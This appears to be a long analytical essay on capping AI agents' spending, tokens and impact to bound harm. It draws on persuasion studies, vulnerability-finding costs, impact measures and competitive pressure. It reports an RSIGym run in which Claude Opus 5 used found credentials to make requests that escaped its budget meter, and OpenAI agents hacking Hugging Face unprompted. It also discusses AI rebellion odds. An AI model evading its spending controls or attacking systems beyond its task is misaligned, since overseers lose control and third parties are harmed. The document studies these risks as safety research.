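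A cap also conflicts with their proposal in one respect, because they expect successful A-corps to grow richer, which gives the AIs more to lose. If an A-corp has only $1,000, the threat of losing it might not deter an agent from doing $50,000 of damage. The law could make up for this by holding the owners personally liable. Courts can already do so in some cases where a company has too little money of its own, and Arbel and colleagues would apply the same rule to A-corps.

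### Budgets that reset

The ranking software with a limit of 1,000 changes a day could do at most 2,000 dollars of harm in a day, but 730,000 dollars in a year. In general, a budget of $B$ that renews every day limits the loss after $T$ days to $h \times B \times T$, which keeps growing for as long as the agent runs.

This may be acceptable if the damage heals. Suppose a fraction $r$ of the outstanding damage $D_t$ disappears each day. The worst case is then

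$$D_{t+1} = (1-r)D_t + hB,$$

and damage that starts at zero never exceeds $hB/r$. If a tenth of the damage to the feed heals each day, the outstanding damage stays below 20,000 dollars however long the software runs. If none of it heals, there is no such ceiling. A daily allowance therefore suits harms that people can repair, while permanent harms need a total that never resets.

*Bounded Agents* sets a separate limit on irreversible effects, alongside limits on blast radius, computing cost, data sensitivity, combinations of actions across domains, and how many times agents can pass work on. The system sets all six when a session begins, and they can only fall as one agent delegates to another. However, a limit of three irreversible effects per session allows 300 in a hundred sessions. To limit permanent harm, someone has to carry the count over from one session to the next.

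Budgets that reset with each task raise the same issue. *FactGate* gives each approved task a new allowance, and Wu acknowledges that the approval process, not the software, limits how much data leaves the company over many days. If each task can release 200 facts and managers approve one task a day, up to 50,000 facts could leave in 250 working days. Managers would need to see the running total, because each request would look small on its own.

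*The Irreversibility Budget* tested a harmful campaign that spread its actions over three budget periods. Because the budget reset each period, the system let through 72 per cent of the campaign. A single account for all three periods, set at 1.5 times the usual limit, either stopped normal work or made no difference.

Designers can combine a limit over a short period, which restricts sudden bursts, with one over a long period, which restricts slow campaigns. The ranking software might be limited to 1,000 changes a day and 50,000 a year. The worst daily loss would still be 2,000 dollars, but the worst yearly loss would fall from 730,000 dollars to 100,000. If the software used its full allowance every day, though, it would have to stop after fifty days.

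In the purchasing simulation, ordinary orders also stopped once a rush had used up the day's budget. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler let a human or other authority approve a limited number of further orders, which restored 93 per cent of the later work and added $75,000 of risk. The system recorded these orders in a separate account and left the normal limit unchanged. The company would have to add the two accounts to know how much it could lose in a day.

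## Harms that use almost none of the capped quantity

Even if designers count every helper, copy and day toward the cap, an agent that has almost reached it can still tell a stranger someone's medical diagnosis. The harm bound relies on the assumption that harm requires the capped quantity, but some harms require almost none of it.

The model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built doesn't show that causing harm takes resources. Its attributes compete for limited resources, but only good things need them. The feasibility limit becomes harder to satisfy as attributes rise, so lowering one never breaks it. In the recommender example, a state with all four attributes at zero is well within the limit, so the limit doesn't keep an agent out of it. Competition gives the agent a reason to lower diversity, because doing so frees resources for other attributes.

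### How cheap harms arise

An agent uses much of its cap when it causes harm by taking things people were using, such as land, electricity or attention. The table lists six ways it can cause harm while using little of the cap.

| How the harm arises | Example | Caps that usually miss it | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Posting a password | Spending, change | A measure of other people's options, or a cap on departure from trusted behaviour |
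| Deception and persuasion | Talking someone out of medical treatment | Spending, change | A cap on how many people the agent contacts |
| Release of stored effects | Deleting the only backup | Spending | A measure of change that compares probabilities |
| Thresholds | Releasing slightly more of a chemical than a water plant can treat | A separate cap on each agent | A shared cap set below the remaining capacity |
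| Wrongs that are not losses of a resource | Discriminating between borrowers | Spending, influence, change in overall totals | A measure that tracks each group separately |
| Omission | Ignoring an alarm | Spending, and any measure that compares the agent with doing nothing | A cap on departure from what trusted staff would do |

Whether a cap catches a leaked secret depends largely on whose options the designers measure. Suppose an agent posts a password that opens 500 customers' private messages, and each customer's chance of keeping those messages private falls from 95 to 40 per cent. A measure that adds up changes in people's options would rise by 275, or 0.55 for each customer. But attainable utility preservation measures the agent's own options, which stay the same. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner considered measuring what humanity could attain, but thought it too complicated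 and used the agent's options as a stand-in. A quantilizer does better here because it would seldom post a password if trusted staff almost never do.

Deleting a backup harms nobody until the original fails. If the data are worth 1 million dollars and the original has a 2 per cent chance of failing this year, deleting the backup creates an expected loss of 20,000 dollars but uses almost no resources. A measure based only on the most likely future would show no change, while one that compared probabilities would include the added 2 per cent chance of losing the data.

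A low enough cap can completely prevent harm that occurs only above a threshold. Suppose a plant can treat 100 kilograms of a chemical a day, factories already release 95, and exceeding the limit would do $1 million of harm. Dividing that harm by the remaining 5 kilograms gives a harm rate of $200,000 per kilogram, so with a cap of 4 kilograms the bound allows a loss of $800,000. The actual loss would be zero, because the agent's 4 kilograms can't push the total past the limit. But two such agents could exceed it together, and so could one agent if the factories increased their releases to 97. The cap therefore has to cover every source and change with the remaining capacity.

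Some wrongs leave every total unchanged. Suppose a lending agent can approve 300 loans, and its applicants are equally qualified and split evenly between two groups. Approving 150 people from each group takes the same money and computing as approving 250 from one and 50 from the other. Designers who track only the number of loans would see no difference. Limiting how far the agent can depart from past decisions wouldn't help either if past lenders discriminated, because the agent would have to stay close to those decisions. Breaking a promise can even save resources, as when an agent promises a customer three hours of checks and then skips them.

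An agent that ignores a fire alarm uses no resources and scores zero on any measure that compares its behaviour with inaction. A spending cap can itself cause an omission, for example if an agent that monitors patients overnight runs out of tokens at 3 a.m. A quantilizer treats doing nothing as one more action with its own probability. If trusted staff ignore one alarm in 1,000, a quantilizer based on their behaviour with $q = 0.01$ ignores at most one in ten, which is a weak limit for a hospital.

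### Persuasion for a few cents

Researchers have measured persuasion more carefully than most other ways of affecting people that use few resources. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI without knowing which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

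Relative to that group, the debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points and the canvassers by 6.9. The AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. Debaters who then practised against the AI and studied its replies still trailed it by 4.1 points.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by 21.3 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, another 2026 paper, found in experiments that AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points.

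None of this was necessarily harmful, but an agent could use the same ability to harm people at little cost. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) put the cost of running the model at about 5 cents a conversation. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so ten minutes of their time cost about £23.

The 2025 researchers spent $199.74 on advertisements to recruit people for 55 conversations, about 70 times what the conversations themselves cost. They estimated that a vote would cost $48 to $74, including advertising, compared with about $100 for human campaigning. A spending cap would restrict such a campaign, but an agent that already talks to thousands of customers needs no advertisements. If one in twenty of its 5-cent conversations changed a vote, roughly the rate used in those estimates, each vote would cost $1.

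When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. This decline makes persuasion a less efficient way to change opinions permanently, but it matters less if the agent only needs someone to make one quick decision, such as sending a payment or sharing a password.

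A false claim takes about as many tokens as a true one, so measuring tokens, time or money can't distinguish the two. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect well, while the number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and people were largely unable to tell which claims were false. A quantilizer that samples from the higher-scoring actions trusted staff might take may not help much either, because staff also try to persuade people, and their best-scoring messages may be the most manipulative.

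Ordinary budgets leave plenty of room for this kind of harm. The AI wrote about 1,900 words, or roughly 2,500 tokens, in an average conversation on policy. Ye and Tan gave their coding agents contracts of 50,000 tokens, which would cover the AI's side of about twenty such conversations.

### What it costs to find a software vulnerability

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do things its owner would not allow. A small act can exploit such a flaw to do great harm, so the cost of finding one gives some idea of what an agent could do with a small budget.

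Several searches for software flaws have published totals. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the results of a 2025 contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws. Anthropic reported a test of 2025 models on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a thousand runs of a newer model on an operating system. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) covers four types of flaw in small software packages.

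| Search | Model or computing cost | Result | Cost per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA contest final, 2025 | $359,000 | 54 planted and 18 real vulnerabilities | About $5,000 |
| GPT-5 on smart contracts, 2025 | $3,476 | 2 new vulnerabilities | About $1,740 |
| Claude Mythos Preview on an operating system, 2026 | Under $20,000 | Several dozen findings | At most about $417 to $833 |
| Agent on small packages, 2026 | About $0.09 per package | Confirmed vulnerabilities | $0.05 to $0.08 |

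These targets differ too much for the table to show a clear trend. The contest total also covers repairs, and DARPA's figure of about 152 dollars is the cost per successful task of any kind. The range for Mythos Preview comes from *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026), which takes "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48. The smart-contract test gives a harm rate directly. Its exploits, or working attacks, were worth 3,694 dollars in a simulation, or about 1.06 dollars of possible theft for each dollar spent.

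The Mythos Preview runs cost an average of less than $20 each. A $5 budget, like the one in *Agent Contracts*, might pay for a quarter of a run, or for examining more than fifty small packages. The $1,000 that Jenkins's agent spent in a weekend would pay for at least fifty runs, enough for one or two findings on average.

However, finding a flaw does not by itself cause harm. Pesoli and colleagues separate the cost of suspecting a flaw from the costs of confirming it, showing that it matters, and repairing it. In an earlier project, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports about the Firefox browser, and its maker, Mozilla, accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that a search of that size might need $5,600 to $56,000 of expert checking, or $255 to $2,545 for each accepted vulnerability. An attacker can skip the repair but still needs a flaw that works against a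 real, defended system, and may find it cheaper to steal a password.

Public records also suggest that finding vulnerabilities cheaply need not lead to harm. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) counted 2.3 times as many disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026 as in 2025, but found no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack. Only 2.4 to 2.8 per cent of the 2026 records named an AI system as the finder, so the rise may have other causes too. The average harm per dollar may therefore still be low. But the bound depends on the worst finding, not the average, and a single serious flaw in a widely used system could cause damage far greater than the cost of finding it.

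### When no useful cap is low enough

Let $L$ be the largest loss people will accept, and $w$ the smallest budget with which the agent can do its work. The cap $B$ has to be at least $w$, and the possible loss $h \times B$ can be at most $L$. Both conditions can hold only if

$$h \le \frac{L}{w}.$$

If people will accept a loss of 1,000 dollars and the task needs 5 dollars, the agent must be unable to cause more than 200 dollars of harm with each dollar it spends. An agent that only buys office supplies might meet this condition.

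A spending cap is little use against an agent that could leak a valuable secret. Pesoli and colleagues give the price of text from Claude Opus 4.6 as 25 dollars per million tokens, so a 20-token message costs 0.05 cents. If leaking the secret would do 1 million dollars of harm, the harm rate is 2 billion dollars per dollar spent. To guarantee a loss of at most 1,000 dollars at that rate, the budget could be no more than one fiftieth of a token. A cap of 19 tokens would stop that message, but it would also stop any useful task, and a shorter message might still reveal the secret.

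A single harm that uses almost none of the capped quantity makes the bound useless, because $h$ is the highest rate of harm per unit of that quantity among all the harms the agent could do. The cap still restrains harms that use a lot of the quantity. Designers can calculate a separate bound for those, but they then need some other protection against the harms that use little.

### Why a fixed cap weakens

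A more capable agent can do more with each unit of a capped resource, so a cap that protects people today may not protect them next year. According to Gizmodo, the token cost of running agents on Anthropic's smart-contract test fell by 70 per cent in half a year. If that continued, a 1,000-dollar budget would have to fall to 300 dollars after six months, 90 after a year, and about 8 after two years to keep buying the same amount of work. That is one measurement on one kind of task, and the trend may not last.

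Success rates have also risen. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same test. In the DARPA contest, teams identified 37 per cent of planted vulnerabilities one year and 86 per cent the next.

In early 2024, according to Lbath and colleagues, language models mostly carried out steps that a person had specified. By October 2025, agents could find, confirm and repair real vulnerabilities without human intervention. A budget too small to hire an expert therefore no longer rules out such work.

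Useful work also gets cheaper, which partly offsets the rise in harm per dollar. A useful cap is possible only when $h \times w \le L$, where $h$ is the harm per dollar and $w$ is the cost of the task. If $h$ triples while $w$ falls by two-thirds, $h \times w$ stays the same, and designers can lower the cap without losing any work. But if $h$ rises tenfold while $w$ only halves, $h \times w$ is five times as large. Designers therefore need a new estimate of $h$ whenever they change the model or its tools. Caps on change and influence should weaken less because they measure effects instead of inputs, although a more capable agent may be better at disguising its effects.

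### Limiting what the agent sends out

Since leaks and lies are both sent in messages, designers could add a limit on outgoing information. Such a limit, like FactGate's cap on the facts an agent can obtain, works well against bulk disclosure but poorly against short secrets. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one person from a million, and a random 12-character password is shorter than most sentences.

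One of the persuasion experiments tested a similar limit. Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of about 55 words, down from 294, and wait about 92 seconds before each reply, to match the debaters' pace. The AI no longer outperformed the coached debaters, but it still shifted opinions by nearly 10 points, compared with about 14 without the limit, so its effect per word was almost four times as large.

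A cap on total words could backfire. An agent limited to 100,000 words could hold about 52 long conversations or 284 short ones, and the short ones would change opinions far more in total. A cap on the number of people the agent talks to would be harder to get around.

The limit also cut the average number of checkable claims in the conversations from about 37 to 12 and lowered people's ratings of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100.

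### Capping influence instead of inputs

A cap on influence can catch a harm that uses few resources if the harm gives the agent more power. Suppose an agent persuades its supervisor to hand over the password to a large group of servers. The conversation costs a few cents, but the agent can now achieve many more goals, and Turner's measure counts that change. If the agent instead talks a patient out of treatment, its own options stay about the same, so the measure barely changes.

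Designers could try to measure everyone's options. The leaked customer password would then count against the cap, and so would deleting a family's photographs. Persuasion would still be hard to count, because someone the agent has talked into voting for Bob can still vote for Alice, so her options haven't changed.

Such a measure would also penalise useful information, such as an accurate flood warning, which changes the options of a whole city. Counting only losses would let the agent send the warning. But the designers would still have to predict how each action would affect every person and decide which of those people's goals to include, which is close to writing the list of values they had hoped to avoid.

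### Forbidding a short list of cheap harms

A more practical reply is to forbid the cheap harms that designers can identify and leave the rest to the cap. Let $h_r$ be the highest harm rate among the remaining harms, $p$ the chance that the barrier against the listed harms fails, and $L_c$ the most those harms could then cost. If the list includes every cheap harm,

$$\text{expected loss} \le h_r B + p L_c.$$

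Suppose the budget is 5 dollars, each dollar can do up to 2 dollars of the remaining harm, and the barrier has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing to stop a leak that would cost 1 million dollars. The expected loss is then at most 110 dollars, with 10 from the agent's spending and 100 from the leak. Halving the budget would lower this limit by only 5 dollars, while halving the barrier's chance of failure would lower it by 50. If the list misses a harm that takes little money to cause, the limit doesn't include it, and the actual loss could be much larger.

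The cap was meant to spare designers from listing everything people value. To prevent these harms they still need a list, but only of the ways a small amount of the capped quantity can do great harm. For a software agent, they can look for these among its tools. If four of its twelve tools can delete files, send messages, move money or change permissions, the designers can require approval for their use. A rule against deleting anything without a backup also protects photographs, even if nobody thought to list them.

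This approach fails when harmful and useful actions go through the same tool. An agent that gives advice has to talk to people, so its designers have to say which kinds of talk are deceptive. A lending agent has to reject some applicants, so its designers have to say which rejections are unfair. Those judgements depend on values, and any value the designers leave out is an unlisted attribute that the cap doesn't protect.

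In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an agent lowers unlisted attributes because doing so frees resources for its goal. An agent is less certain to cause a harm that designers left off their list, because some of these harms free no resources. Posting a password frees nothing, for example, so an agent that maximises advertising revenue has little reason to do it unless someone pays. But the agent may have a reason to deceive users if that raises revenue. It may also delete a backup to free storage, or skip a promised check to save computing time. A tighter cap makes these savings more valuable to the agent. Designers could therefore start the list with harms that use little of the capped quantity but raise the proxy score, or that save some of the capped quantity.

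However, designers may not foresee every reason an agent could have to cause harm. Lbath and colleagues note that nobody directed the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 to attack other organisations' systems. Designers can add a harm to the list after an incident like this, but by then the harm has already happened once.

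## What caps cost in usefulness and competition

Tightening a cap limits harm, but it also limits useful work. A platform that allows its ranking software only 1,000 changes a day gives up whatever good the next thousand would have done. It loses that work even if it has no competitors, and it may also lose users to a rival whose software has no limit. These losses can differ greatly in size. A hospital might hardly notice if its scheduling agent did 1 per cent less, but a trading firm whose agent is 1 per cent slower might lose every deal to a faster one.

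### What a larger budget buys

Unsolved math problems give a clear measure of the work lost to a cap, because a computer can check whether an agent has solved them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test on 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. Five AI models each got one attempt at every conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. They had to write a full proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247. The other models solved none, and every failed attempt ran out of budget.

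Epoch AI also gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and changes to its setup. Across all attempts, it solved five conjectures for over $220,000, or more than $44,000 each. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom give an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per solution at the $300 limit. The extra attempts followed no fixed plan, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the later solutions cost much more than the first two.

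The five conjectures account for 14 successful attempts, and the costs of those attempts show roughly what a tighter or looser cap on each attempt would have lost.

| Cap on each attempt | Successful attempts within the cap | Conjectures solved |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2 of 14 | 1 |
| $200 | 6 of 14 | 2 |
| $300 | 10 of 14 | 2 |
| $500 | 12 of 14 | 4 |
| $700 | 13 of 14 | 5 |

A cap of $700 would have lost none of the five. On 56 of the other conjectures, the model failed in all 172 attempts, so a cap there would only have saved money. The sample is small, though, and an agent that knew it had only $100 might have worked differently.

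The test also shows how easily a pricing error can let a model exceed its spending limit. OpenAI hadn't published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software calculated its costs using an older model's rates, which were about half as high. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had used $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated every cost and left a $405 disproof out of the official score. The same mistake in a total cap would nearly double the possible loss.

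### Where returns flatten

On some kinds of work, a larger token budget hardly improves results. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave six leading models far more tokens than evaluations usually allow (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). The table shows the average gain over the highest budget in common use.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points out of 100) |
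|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

A cap reduces quality least on the medical questions, where 625 times the usual budget added only 0.3 points. If the harm rate per token stayed the same, a cap at the usual budget would lower the harm bound by a factor of 625 with almost no loss of quality. But dangerous medical advice fits within 16,000 tokens, so the lower bound would help mainly against harms that take sustained work.

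The mathematics result is less certain than the table suggests. It comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues also counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was right, but a user might see only the last one.

Token caps restrict agents most on long tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on work that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. This pattern comes from cybersecurity and software engineering and may not hold elsewhere. Where it holds, a cap of a few million tokens barely affects short tasks but rules out long ones. In one simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

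A fixed cap also limits newer models more. When the token budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million, the length of cybersecurity tasks that the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. A cap that makes an agent only slightly less useful today may therefore make it much less useful after the next upgrade, even though the upgrade may also be a reason to tighten the cap.

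AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same amount to the success rate. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, or about 5 points per doubling. The harm bound, by contrast, doubles each time. Let $V$ be the value of a completed task, $a$ the success rate with one unit of budget, and $b$ the amount each doubling adds. If the worst loss always occurred, the net value would be

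$$G(B) = V(a + b\log_2 B) - hB,$$

which is highest when

$$B = \frac{bV}{h\ln 2}.$$

If a task is worth $100, each doubling of the token budget adds 5 percentage points to the success rate, and a million tokens can do at most $1 of harm, the best cap is about 7.2 million tokens. A task worth ten times as much would justify a cap ten times as high. The formula can't hold for very large budgets, since no success rate can exceed 100 per cent, but it shows why a moderate cap can prevent a lot of harm with little loss of usefulness.

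An owner who cares only about money would also limit how much an agent spends on each attempt. The cost per success is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI found that on difficult tasks this cost falls at first as the budget grows, then rises as failing agents spend longer on hopeless approaches. Past the lowest point, it is cheaper to stop and start again, so capping each attempt there costs the owner nothing. A cap on the agent's total resources would also have to count what the new attempts use.

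Agents sometimes don't spend their whole budget. In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to improve another language model, with $500 to spend on training, testing and other services. They then repeated four of the runs with $1,000, and none used the full amount. Three did better than before, two of them by less than 3 percentage points. The fourth spent nearly twice as much as before and did 6 points worse. Because each of the four was run only once at each budget, chance could explain these differences.

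A cap on tokens can greatly reduce an agent's ability to carry out cyber-attacks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. Most agents don't need to be good at breaking into networks, so limiting that ability may be the reason for the cap. But a company that uses an agent to test its own defences would miss more flaws.

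### Can a limit on impact be both safe and useful?

Token budgets are easy to vary and test, but limits on impact are harder to assess. When Alex Turner proposed a way to measure impact in 2018, a critic doubted that any limit on impact could be safe, useful and independent of human values at once.

What counts as a catastrophe depends on what people value. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, did no great damage. But if people had valued human superiority at Go above almost everything else, its victory would have been a catastrophe. A measure that ignores values has to treat AlphaGo the same way in both cases, so it must either permit the catastrophe or forbid harmless work. A measure strict enough to be safe under every possible set of values would forbid nearly everything.

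The critic also showed that a useless measure can easily look safe. Suppose an agent can score at most 1, and every plan except doing nothing carries a penalty of 2. The agent will always do nothing. This rule satisfied most of the conditions Turner had suggested for a good impact measure, so the critic wanted to add the condition that the agent can still do most of what people use AI for.

Turner replied that people's actual goals are rarely so easy to ruin. A low-impact agent could win at Go and still leave people able to beat it later, even if only by switching it off. He argued that real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals. He challenged critics to describe a terrible outcome that his kind of measure would score as low impact. He also said that nobody had yet found a goal his agent couldn't pursue in some low-impact way.

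These replies are stronger for disasters than for ordinary harms. A leaked medical record doesn't threaten humanity, but the patient can't make it private again. Turner also accepted that his measure doesn't address suffering that might occur inside an AI's own computations. The critic is right that values have to enter somewhere, and in the harm bound they enter through the estimate of $h$.

Another objection is that people want advanced AI because its effects will be large. They may need it to help enforce agreements on dangerous technology, negotiate between rivals and improve institutions. On this view, the most likely disaster is gradual: AI makes the world change faster, people understand less of what is happening, and they can't risk slowing down because they expect others to carry on. The help they need could change the world as much as the disaster would, so a measure of total change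 wouldn't distinguish the two. Low impact would suit people who had already agreed not to transform the world and feared doing so by accident.

Turner answered that limiting how far each agent can push the world would slow these changes and make sudden gains in any one agent's power less likely. He hoped for a measure under which a group's combined impact never exceeded the sum of its members' budgets, but this is hard to achieve, for example when agents back each other up. He mainly wanted to use low-impact agents for the narrower purpose of answering technical questions and helping researchers design AI that people could trust with larger tasks. But acting on the answers could still have large effects, and he expected that someone would eventually raise the limit too far.

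### Why competition favours agents without caps

Competition gives firms a reason to raise or remove the caps on their agents. Suppose two delivery firms run similar agents. If both cap their agents, each firm earns $100 a day. If one removes its cap, it earns $120 and the other earns $70. If both remove their caps, their agents bid up the price of the same drivers and advertisements, and each firm earns $90. Each firm therefore earns $20 more by removing its cap, whatever the other does, although both earn less with no caps than if both had kept them. These figures leave out harm to values nobody listed, such as quiet streets, because most of that harm falls on people outside the firms.

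Firms that don't cap their agents can take over a market even if no firm changes its policy. Suppose these firms start with a tenth of the market and grow by 15 per cent a year, while capped firms grow by 5 per cent. The uncapped firms will have half the market in about 24 years. Investors who see this coming may move their money sooner, and capped firms may raise their caps to keep that money.

How fast uncapped firms gain market share depends heavily on the size of their advantage. If they grew by 6 per cent instead of 15, they would need about 232 years to reach half the market. The advantage should be small where returns flatten early, where agents rarely reach their limits, or where owners have to pay for the damage. It should be larger for long projects and for races with one winner. At 5 points per doubling of spending, a rival gains little by spending twice as much, but about 17 points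 by spending ten times as much.

Mathematical research can be a race, because credit usually goes to whoever solves a problem first. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs from OpenAI. A better model, a larger budget or both could explain why OpenAI solved so many. A mathematician whose agent was limited to $300 would have lost several of these races either way, but a tight cap reduces the chance of winning the next one.

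Companies' limits on their own development face similar pressure. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge concerned developing models, not what an agent may spend, but Anthropic's decision to drop it shows how hard it is to keep a voluntary limit when rivals have none.

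### The case for restrained AI

Some people argue that the world would be better off if AI systems never pursued goals on an unlimited scale, even if this made them less competitive. An AI that faithfully served one company or government without limit could impose that group's values on everyone. If no AI has unlimited ambitions, they argue, no single mistake or set of values is likely to decide the future. Change would probably be slower, giving people more time to correct problems.

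Supporters of restraint have a partial answer to the competitive argument. Most people don't want to take over the world, so an AI without an open-ended goal could still find plenty of customers by curing a disease or running a shop. The alternative, making an AI faithful to its owner's intentions, is also expensive, so the expense of restraint should be compared with that. Supporters also suggest that enough restrained AIs could together stop an unrestrained one from taking over.

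The last suggestion is doubtful if the restrained AIs have strict caps, since stopping a powerful rival might take more resources than their caps allow. Restraint also needs a careful definition. Someone could ask one agent to plan how to make as much profit as possible and another to carry out the plan, and each task would look limited on its own. A shared spending cap would at least restrict the second agent. More fundamentally, the hopeful view depends on people having already agreed to keep unrestrained AI out of use, which competition makes difficult.

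*Risk-Averse AIs*, published by the research organisation Forethought, proposes keeping more of an AI's usefulness by limiting how much it wants for itself, not what it can do for its owner. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue that an AI that values each extra dollar less than the last need not stop working hard once it has earned a little, because its attitude to gambles doesn't determine its effort. They say developers could train it to work equally hard with $10 or $1,000, and conclude that risk-averse AIs could be about as useful as ones that are indifferent to risk.

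One argument is that risk aversion might even make an AI with the wrong goals more useful, because people could afford to pay it for honest work. Suppose a task would lower the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50 to 49 per cent. An AI that valued each additional unit of resources equally would want almost 2 per cent of the universe in return, while a risk-averse AI in the same example would accept about $2.

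Critics argue that if an AI works only for payment, people get work only as good as they can measure, which is a serious limit because safety research is especially hard to judge. Thornley and MacAskill suggest delayed payment, audits, and a debate in which a second AI criticises the work. Waiting five years to pay would raise the necessary payment in their main example from $394 to about $633. Their case is good in theory, but it relies on an analogy with human employees. The proposal also sets no cap, so it doesn't protect what the owner's goal leaves out.

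### Making caps easier to keep

The most direct way to deal with competition is to impose the same cap on everyone. In the delivery example, a firm gains $20 a day by breaking the rule. If inspectors catch a tenth of violations, the fine for each day's violation has to exceed $200 to make obeying the better option. Inspectors need a unit that everyone measures the same way, access to the meters, and authority over firms that could move their agents abroad.

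They also have to look for spending that bypasses the meter. In one RSIGym run, which Meng and colleagues excluded from their results, Claude Opus 5 found the credentials for its own model and tested whether requests made with them would count against its budget. They didn't, and it made 15 successful requests, worth about 6 cents, before a monitoring agent reported it and the researchers stopped the run. The same gap could have allowed much more spending.

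A single cap for all work would be too loose for dangerous tasks or too tight for harmless ones. Regulators could instead set each cap by dividing the loss people will accept by the most harm the agent can do per dollar it spends. Suppose an agent that drafts leaflets for a person to check can do at most 10 cents of harm per dollar, while an agent that moves customers' money can do $20. If people will accept a loss of $1,000 from either, the caps are $10,000 and $50. Owners would then have a reason to describe risky work as safe, so someone else would have to classify it. Where the work is both risky and expensive, as in searching for software flaws, even a correctly calculated cap may prevent it.

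If people could approve larger budgets, an agent could continue when the work seemed worth the risk, but it is hard to know which requests to approve. In the Erdős test, 66 of GPT-6 Astra's 68 attempts reached the $300 limit, and with more money the model solved only three of those conjectures. An approver would have had to identify those three in advance to get the solutions without paying for dozens of failures. Agents' own predictions are little help, because agents tend to expect success long after a run has started to fail.

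A reviewer deciding whether to extend an agent's budget needs evidence of progress, an estimate of how much harm the extra budget could do, and time to consider both. Each extension also has to count towards the total, or a series of small ones will remove the cap. If the reviewer works for the agent's owner, a rival's success will make it harder to refuse requests, so someone outside the company should review the largest ones.
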